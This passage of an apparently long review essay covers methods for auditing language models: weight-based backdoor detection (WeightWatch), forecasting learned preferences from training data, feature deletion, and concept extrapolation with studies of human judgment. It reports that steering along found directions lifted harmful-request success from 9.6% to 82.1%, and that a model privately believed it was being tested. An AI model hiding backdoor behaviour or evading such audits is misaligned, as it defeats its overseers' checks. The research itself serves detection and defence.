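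A few examples may not be enough either. In one model with a backdoor, PCA separated prompts with the trigger from the rest when the data included 313 harmful prompts with the trigger, but not when it included 10. Zhong and Raghunathan also cite a benchmark in which SAEs scored an F1 of 0.702 at detecting concepts when half the examples were positive and 0.239 when 1% were. PCA's score fell from 0.695 to 0.038. The benchmark is weaker evidence for the objection than the backdoor experiment, because F1 combines the share of positives found with the share of flagged examples that are positive, so it falls when positives are rare even if the detector is just as good. A detector that catches 70% of positives and wrongly flags 30% of negatives has an F1 of 0.70 on balanced data and about 0.04 when 1% of examples are positive.

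The objection applies only partly to the traces of narrow fine-tuning, because the shift in activations appears even on unrelated text. But none of those 33 models had a secret trigger, and a behavior that depends on one might not shift the activations on text without the trigger.

Zhong and Raghunathan's alternative, WeightWatch, reads the weights. It subtracts a weight matrix of the original model from the same matrix in the fine-tuned one and splits the difference into simple parts:

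ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(original) = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part turns an input along the direction v into an output along the direction u, and σ is the size of the part. The parts with the largest σ are where fine-tuning changed the layer's output most. WeightWatch keeps 20 directions u from each of two matrices per layer, or 1,280 for a model with 32 layers. This step uses no text.

While the model is in use, WeightWatch tracks the highest and lowest similarity between the activations and each direction, and flags any input that sets a new high or low. If n ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the last one has a 1/n chance of setting a new high on a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the chance that this input causes a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this bound falls to 1% after 256,000 inputs.

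Across nine kinds of backdoored model, WeightWatch flagged between 56% and 100% of responses to prompts with the trigger, and at most 1.04% of ordinary ones. On five of these models, it caught 99% to 100% of prompts with the trigger, whereas a method based on the size of the activation differences caught 12% to 97%. It also flagged 36% to 95% of questions about topics that three models had supposedly unlearned. The ordinary inputs only set the normal range, so they don't have to contain the trigger, and detection can even get worse if they do. WeightWatch caught only two-thirds of the uses of one backdoor, probably because the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI", were also common in the ordinary conversations.

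Finding an unknown behavior is harder than flagging a suspicious input, because someone has to work out what each direction means. Zhong and Raghunathan looked for unknown behaviors in three widely used models by collecting the conversations that produced new extreme values along these directions. For OLMo, these conversations included many requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and for Llama, many were about equations. Because OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, they could trace its unusual topics to a collection of shared chatbot conversations.

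Zhong and Raghunathan have weaker evidence for their finding that Qwen's fine-tuning data included Chinese ideological content. The Chinese word for "socialism" appeared in 15 of Qwen's record-setting conversations, compared with 11 of OLMo's and 10 of Llama's. They acknowledge that this kind of audit, like activation methods, can reveal only behavior that occurs in the conversations it uses, so a backdoor would stay hidden unless someone happened to type the trigger.

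Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also start from the weights, comparing each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Their test models include some with backdoors, and they report that the comparison helps an auditor find hidden behaviors.

### Forecasts before training

It would be cheaper to find a problem in the data before training on it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, call this task Data2Behavior and propose a method for it, Manipulating Data Features (MDF). They run every example in a candidate dataset through the untrained model, meaning the model before fine-tuning, and average the activations at the last token of each example. Then they ask the model test questions and add this average, h, to its activations a in every layer:

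a′ = a + αh

The number α sets the strength of the addition. The idea is that the average carries faint signals of what a model would learn from the data, and that adding it makes those signals visible in the answers.

To test this, Wang and colleagues used datasets designed to instill a preference without mentioning it. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found anything wrong with these datasets. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, named the preferred item when asked for its favorite animal, leader or place.

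| Preference in the data | Before | MDF forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts were close. The third had the right direction but missed almost all of the change, and the fourth had the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues call the New York result an anomaly and do not explain it.

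They also forecast how often the model would give unsafe responses after fine-tuning on data with no harmful requests. The rate before fine-tuning was 40.75%.

| Fine-tuning data | MDF forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, including safety topics | 47.25% | 41.85% |
| Instructions, no safety topics | 52.10% | 44.85% |
| Secure code | 45.05% | 47.85% |
| Insecure code | 44.85% | 45.40% |

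MDF correctly forecast an increase in all four cases. But a company that used the forecasts to pick the safest dataset would have chosen the insecure code, although the instructions with safety topics were the safest.

These results also depend heavily on the strength α. Wang and colleagues tried strengths from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, but someone who didn't yet know the outcome couldn't choose the strength this way. For the instructions with safety topics, the forecast fell from 47.25% at a strength of 2 to 0.5% at a strength of 3, because too strong an addition turns the model's output into nonsense.

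The method needs little compute and few examples. A forecast for the panda data took 449 seconds on one processor, compared with 2,519 seconds for fine-tuning, and four examples were enough to show the upward trend for Reagan. However, every example in these datasets carried the preference. If only 1% did, the preference would contribute about a hundredth as much to the average, and Wang and colleagues expect mixed data to be harder.

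Human feedback data can also encode preferences that nobody meant to teach, such as the preference for longer or more flattering responses that tie training tries to counter. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) describes a way to list the preferences in a feedback dataset and finds that a fairly small set accounts for much of the variation between people. The list is short enough for a person to read in full, but it doesn't show which preferences are unintended, and a model trained on the data may not learn all of them.

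### Deleting a feature

Once an auditor has found an unwanted feature, the simplest remedy is to remove its direction from the activations. If u is a direction of length 1, the operation is

a′ = a − (a · u)u.

Removing a feature along (1, 0) from activations (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). The model still runs but can no longer use the information that direction carried in that layer.

The 2024 work on sparse feature circuits combined this with human judgment. A person reads descriptions of the features that influence a model's answer and deletes the features that are irrelevant to the task. In a model that infers people's professions from their biographies, for example, the person could delete features that respond to gender. This requires no examples in which gender and profession conflict, so it could work even when the two are perfectly correlated in the training data. The person supplies the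 outside information, and has to know what the task is and recognize each feature from its description.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, from 2025, removes chosen directions during fine-tuning, so the model must learn the task without them. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tested it against the constant shift in narrowly trained models and found that it had limited success. Mixing general text into the fine-tuning data worked better and doesn't require knowing which concept to remove.

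Deleting a feature can also remove behavior the developers wanted. Zhong and Raghunathan changed activations along the directions that WeightWatch had found in a model trained to block harmful responses. This change, together with a short addition to the prompt, raised the success rate of harmful requests from 9.6% to 82.1%. In another model, which had undergone unlearning, the same approach recovered 77% of the original performance on hazardous biology questions. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested seem to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. A feature may therefore remain in a model after it stops affecting the model's answers, and later changes could bring it back.

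### From components to descriptions

By late 2026, several groups were questioning whether interpreting a language model requires an SAE. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap look at what each neuron adds to a model's output instead of what activates it. A neuron may respond to many unrelated inputs, but it added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also conclude that people can describe neurons concisely and predict what they do. If these findings hold up, auditors could skip the compute-intensive step of training a dictionary of features, and would not have to worry about which text it was trained on. However, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons usually recognized harmful text less well than classifiers trained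 on labeled examples.

The larger change is in researchers' goals. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of splitting networks into components and explaining how they all fit together. The team now favors work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months, such as tracing the causes of unwanted behavior and detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so auditors learn less from reading their output. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move toward practical problems in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

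Newer tools translate activations directly into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One copy describes a list of activations in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. As in an SAE, the training signal is how well the rebuilt activations match the originals, so no labels are needed. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. On a benchmark where automated agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

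This training explicitly rewards a description only for helping the copy rebuild the activations, not for being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools on models in use, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

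## Human judgment and the case for safer interaction

Most of these methods end with a person making a judgment, such as which of two heads to keep or whether a cluster of heatmaps shows a shortcut. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman of Aligned AI base a safety argument on this judgment. Their approach, which they call concept extrapolation, sensibly extends a concept that an AI system learned in one setting to another where its meaning is unclear.

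### The argument

In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview by Daniel Filan, Armstrong gives the concept of energy as an example. Physicists' concept of energy changed with relativity but is clearly continuous with the old one. He thinks an AI system's goals need similar updating, because a system that learns more about the world will meet cases its original goal didn't cover. The argument runs as follows:

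1. Training data leaves a system's goal ambiguous, because several goals fit the data equally well.
2. Unlabeled data from new situations shows where those goals lead to different answers.
3. The system can then ask a person which goal is right, or act in a way that is acceptable under all of them.
4. The system therefore makes fewer errors by silently following the wrong goal.

The cow and camel photos and the CoinRun agents support the first premise. For the second, Armstrong describes training images that show either a zero above a zero or a one above a one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could use the left curve of the upper zero or hundreds of other pieces. If the unlabeled images include zeros above ones, the useful distinction is between top and bottom. If they include digits with mismatched halves, a finer distinction matters. The unlabeled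 data thus narrows a huge number of possible goals to the few worth asking about.

### Two photos of tanks

In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman propose showing people what each candidate classifier responds to. They illustrate this with an apocryphal story about the Pentagon. In the 1998 version they quote, a network learned in the 1980s to detect tanks hidden among trees but gave random answers on new photos. The researchers had taken every tank photo on a cloudy day and every other photo on a sunny one, so the network had learned to detect the color of the sky.

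Leask and colleagues recreated the story with the weather reversed, though the story itself is not evidence of a real failure. They trained a network on photos of tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark days, and it separated them perfectly. On unlabeled photos with a weaker link between tanks and brightness, its scores no longer separated tank photos from empty forests. Their algorithm then produced a second classifier that also fit the original labels.

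To compare the classifiers, the researchers picked the unlabeled photo on which they disagreed most strongly in each direction. The first classifier labeled one photo "tank" and the second labeled it "forest", while the other photo got the opposite labels. The researchers think a person can tell from these two photos which classifier is right. For cows and camels, the pair might be a cow on sand and a camel on grass.

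This demonstration is weak evidence that the approach works in practice. Leask and colleagues report no accuracy figures, and they knew the shortcut because they had planted it. A commenter who asked how the method worked was told that the details would appear in a forthcoming paper. The later results for ACE measure the classifiers' accuracy, not how well people choose between them.

### Whether the right goal is among the candidates

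Armstrong thinks that getting the right goal onto a list of candidate goals is harder than choosing it from the list. If a system has learned from videos of happy people, and its candidate goals are to produce more such videos and to make people happy, he would consider most of the problem solved. He expects a system with a good model of the world to find the second goal fairly easily, since real happiness explains the videos far better than something like stock prices does. He says he has not proved this.

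Asking doesn't help if none of the heads has learned the right goal. In the earlier example with photos taken at dusk, both heads mislabel every daylight photo of a cow on sand, so the system would never ask about those daylight photos.

Filan's main objection in the AXRP interview is that the list of candidates is endless. The Bitcoin blockchain, a record of transactions, grows almost every day, so its length keeps reaching new values. All the evidence so far fits both the goal of keeping Filan's bank balance high and the goal of keeping it high until the blockchain reaches a certain length and then making it low.

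Armstrong agrees that the number of possible goals is huge and growing, but says few of them are useful. He would exclude goals that arbitrarily reverse by favoring simple goals, using evidence of how people want their values to behave, and perhaps adding an explicit rule against such reversals. When Filan asks how a programmer would write that rule, Armstrong suggests averaging over the possible goals. He reasons that a goal that suddenly reverses is no more plausible than one that suddenly doubles in strength, so such oddities should roughly cancel out.

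Filan pointed out that the average of a goal and its reverse is zero, but this is true only if they have equal weights. If the ordinary goal has value X and a weight of 90%, and its reverse has a weight of 10%, the average is 0.9X − 0.1X = 0.8X, which still has the right sign. Armstrong compares this to the problem of induction, where people also have to assume that the future will resemble the past. His reply is reasonable, but it means the weights have to come from somewhere other than the data. The problem also arises in ordinary classifiers, where a candidate head could reverse its answers for a new camera.

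Commenters raised related doubts about Aligned AI's HappyFaces benchmark, in which a word and a facial expression sometimes conflict. One thought the task was a clustering problem. A program could sort the unlabeled images into four groups, match two of them to the labeled images, and get two classifiers from the two ways of labeling the other two groups. If this method failed, the commenter argued, a system that had to handle every possible split would need more than two classifiers.

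The same commenter said that using prior knowledge of the features would be cheating on a benchmark, but a customer buying a safety product would want that knowledge built in. Aligned AI replied that it meant the method to supplement models that engineers with relevant expertise already train and monitor. This makes the safety claim more modest, because those engineers may catch some of the missing candidates.

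### Whether the new data contains a conflict

If two goals conflict in a share m of cases, the chance that N random cases include no conflict is (1 − m)ᴺ. If a conflict occurs once in 1,000 cases, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of missing it, and reducing that chance to 5% takes a sample of about 3,000. Finding one conflict may not be enough, since the methods usually train on many. In the long term, Aligned AI aims to detect an ambiguity from a single image, or even from one that the system only predicts it might see.

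Larger samples do not help with conflicts that begin only after the makers have collected the data. A backdoor with a secret trigger is an extreme case.

### Whether people notice a shortcut

The third premise requires a person to recognize the right candidate. Most of the relevant studies address a slightly different question, whether people can tell from an explanation that a single model relies on a shortcut. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model.

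Participants rated how likely they would be to recommend each dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some classifiers relied on a planted signal, which could be a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Adding the signal to a photo made these classifiers switch to the associated breed more than 85% of the time. The researchers warned only one of two randomly assigned groups of participants about possible spurious signals.

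Participants saw predictions alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. SmoothGrad produces a heatmap by averaging over noisy copies of a photo. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that someone has defined with example images. Influence functions rank training photos by their effect on a prediction. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
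|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the median rating of spurious models from 4 to a neutral 3. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the spurious models. TCAV tests only the concepts it is given, so it suits a user who already suspects the tag. With influence functions, people gave every model the same rating, so the explanations made them more doubtful without helping them tell good models from bad ones.

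The explanations were part of the problem. Adebayo and colleagues compared SmoothGrad heatmaps of tagged dog photos with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the maps scored 0.76 for models that relied on the tag and 0.73 for models that did not. Someone who saw a highlighted tag could therefore learn little about whether the model relied on it.

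Google PAIR gives an example of the opposite error. One of its models classified animals by color, but the heatmaps highlighted the face and body, which look like sensible features to use. Heatmaps are also poor at showing that a model relies on something being absent, such as a watermark.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment that tested whether 1,150 online participants could predict a vision classifier's answers on seven new images after studying five examples. One task used a classifier biased by its training photos of huskies and wolves. Uninformative explanations made people's predictions worse than no explanation did.

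*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a common scale for comparing explanation methods and argues, more optimistically, that some may reveal shortcuts nobody suspected. This does not contradict the ratings in the table, because a person can miss the evidence of a shortcut even when an explanation contains it.

### Whether people describe the problem correctly

Noticing that something is wrong is only the first step. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked 15 computer science students to describe groups of photos in which a model often failed to detect an object. The algorithms Domino and PlaneSpot had assembled some of the groups, and the others were random samples of the model's errors. The researchers then found new photos matching each description and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least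 20 points below its overall accuracy on the object.

| Source of the photos | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. The figures cover the 136 of 180 descriptions for which the researchers found at least 15 matching photos.

Descriptions that fit the photos in a group well were no more likely to be correct. Even those that matched at least 15 of the 20 photos were correct only 60% of the time. Johnson and colleagues think this is because the algorithms select errors, so a group might consist of failures on snowy photos even if the model does well on most snowy photos. Three students described each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups that the algorithms assembled.

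These errors matter for concept extrapolation because people can also draw the wrong explanation from two photos. If the two classifiers disagree about a dark photo of a tank, a person might think they differ in how they respond to trees. Johnson and colleagues suggest letting people search for examples that contradict their explanation, which would help here too.

Shortcuts are easier to recognize when a model's features are shown as words or pictures. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, used models that score an image on concepts, such as "beach" or "hooked seabird beak", and then predict the class from those scores. Six people marked the concepts that seemed spurious. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for a model whose concepts are image patches (PIP-Net) and one whose concepts are words (Post-hoc CBM).

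| Treatment | Image patches | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 25.8% |
| Marked concepts removed | 74.4% | 13.9% |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 51.9% |

Removing concepts made the word-based model worse, probably because it had few others to rely on. Ordinary retraining introduced new background concepts, including "water" and "bamboo". Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, uses the scores for the marked concepts as rough attribute annotations. It gives more weight to images that break the usual pattern, such as a waterbird on grass, and adds spurious features to some of the images that fit the pattern.

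People's judgments were clearly useful, but the task was easier than finding an unknown shortcut. Participants were told to look for spurious concepts, and "beach" is an obvious one in a bird classifier. When a language model did the marking instead, the word-based model's accuracy rose to 58.3%, which is similar to the result with human marking given how much the results varied.

### Studies with clinicians

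Medical experts know more about which features a model should use, but they may still struggle to recognize a shortcut. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) points out that unusual model behavior can be clinically valid but rare, so an expert often has to inspect it by hand.

In a randomized experiment in 2022 and 2023, 457 US hospital clinicians diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure that included chest X-rays. Their accuracy without AI was 73.0%. Predictions from an unbiased model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with image-based explanations. Predictions from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Explanations gave clinicians little protection against the biased model, since accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with them, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

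*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a similar result with 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding SmoothGrad heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. The review also describes an experiment in which 118 people who were not medical experts preferred counterfactual images to two kinds of heatmap and found the counterfactuals easier to understand. A counterfactual image shows how the original would have to change for the model to give a different answer.

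In *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, three pathologists later reviewed such images, using a checklist to record which tissue features were present before and after each change. This is closer to comparing two candidate classifiers than reading a heatmap is, because the expert can see what differs.

People may keep a false belief they got from a model even after experience with its mistakes. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classified some patients as especially sensitive to a treatment. Physicians gave those patients the treatment more often and judged it more effective for them, although the recoveries they saw showed no such difference. The same thing happened in a second experiment, in which the treatment did not work for anyone.

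Warnings seem to help people avoid relying on flawed models. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments with an invented diagnosis task and finds that warnings about AI error make people less likely to adopt an AI system's bias. This fits the dog-breed results, where only people who received a warning rejected a spurious model.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) argues that explanations can be worthwhile even if they do not reliably reveal spurious correlations, because they can help users tell correct answers from incorrect ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, offers the untested hypothesis that this depends on how hard the answer is to check. A doctor can quickly inspect a region that a program has marked on a mammogram, but checking a written diagnosis takes much of the same reasoning as making one. If the hypothesis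 is right, asking people to choose between two photos should work well only when the difference is visible.

None of these experiments tested Armstrong and Gorman's proposal, in which people choose between classifiers using photos that the classifiers label differently. This choice may be easier than judging a single model, because the disagreement already shows the person that something is ambiguous.

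### The cost of asking

Suppose one head follows the animal rule and the other follows the background rule. The system asks a person about every photo on which they differ, and the person answers one question in ten wrongly. For 1,000 photos, the numbers are:

| Mix rate | Questions | Errors with the background rule alone | Errors after asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
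| 0.2 | 200 | 200 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 500 | 50 |

Asking about every disputed photo prevents 90% of the errors that the background rule would cause. But if the classifier already follows the animal rule, it makes no errors without asking, so asking would add 20 at a mix rate of 0.2. On average, asking reduces errors only if the classifier has more than a 10% chance of following the background rule.

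The system needs far fewer questions if it uses the answers to choose a rule, because each answer is then evidence about its goal as well as about one photo. At a mix rate of 0.2, a system that asks one question has a 10% chance of choosing the background rule and making 200 errors. The average is still 20 errors, but they all occur in the cases where it chooses the wrong rule. If the system asks about three photos and follows the majority, the chance of choosing wrongly falls to 2.8% and the average to 5.6 errors. With five questions, the figures are about 0.9% and 1.7 errors.

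These gains depend on the person's mistakes being independent. Someone who misunderstands the difference between the classifiers will probably give the same wrong answer five times. People may also look too quickly. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), some of the AI system's explanations contained a hidden instruction to test participants' attention, and 87% of the participants shown it didn't notice it. The researchers concluded that they had hidden it too well to measure whether people took the task seriously, but also that most people didn't read every explanation in detail. A system that asks 200 questions per 1,000 cases may get less careful answers than one that asks five.

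### Acting cautiously

A system that cannot ask which goal is intended could look for an action that is acceptable under every candidate goal. Armstrong suggests adding the logarithms of how well an action serves each goal. If a system divides 10 hours between two goals, giving a hours to one and b to the other, the sum ln a + ln b is highest when each goal gets five hours. The sum falls without limit as either share approaches zero, so the system never abandons a goal completely.

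Pursuing both goals works only if they are compatible. In Filan's example, one goal is a high bank balance and the other is a low one, so no action serves both. Armstrong accepts that directly opposed values are a problem and describes the method as a placeholder. Classification has the same problem when no label satisfies both rules, as with a cow on sand, and the cautious choice is then to give no answer. Caution can also reduce performance, as it did for the CoinRun agent that pursued both goals.

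Filan also doubted that lessons from image classifiers would carry over to much more powerful systems. Armstrong replied in the AXRP interview that he would not rely on a method just because it worked on images. He was using the image experiments to develop a theory, which would have to be solid enough to justify using the method on a powerful system. He had written a mathematical framework for comparing old and new concepts but was not yet sure it was useful.

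He also regards asking people as a stopgap for systems much less capable than humans, and expects it to fail eventually. One replacement he proposes is idealized human feedback, based on what people themselves would consider better judgment. The system would have to extrapolate this concept correctly too.
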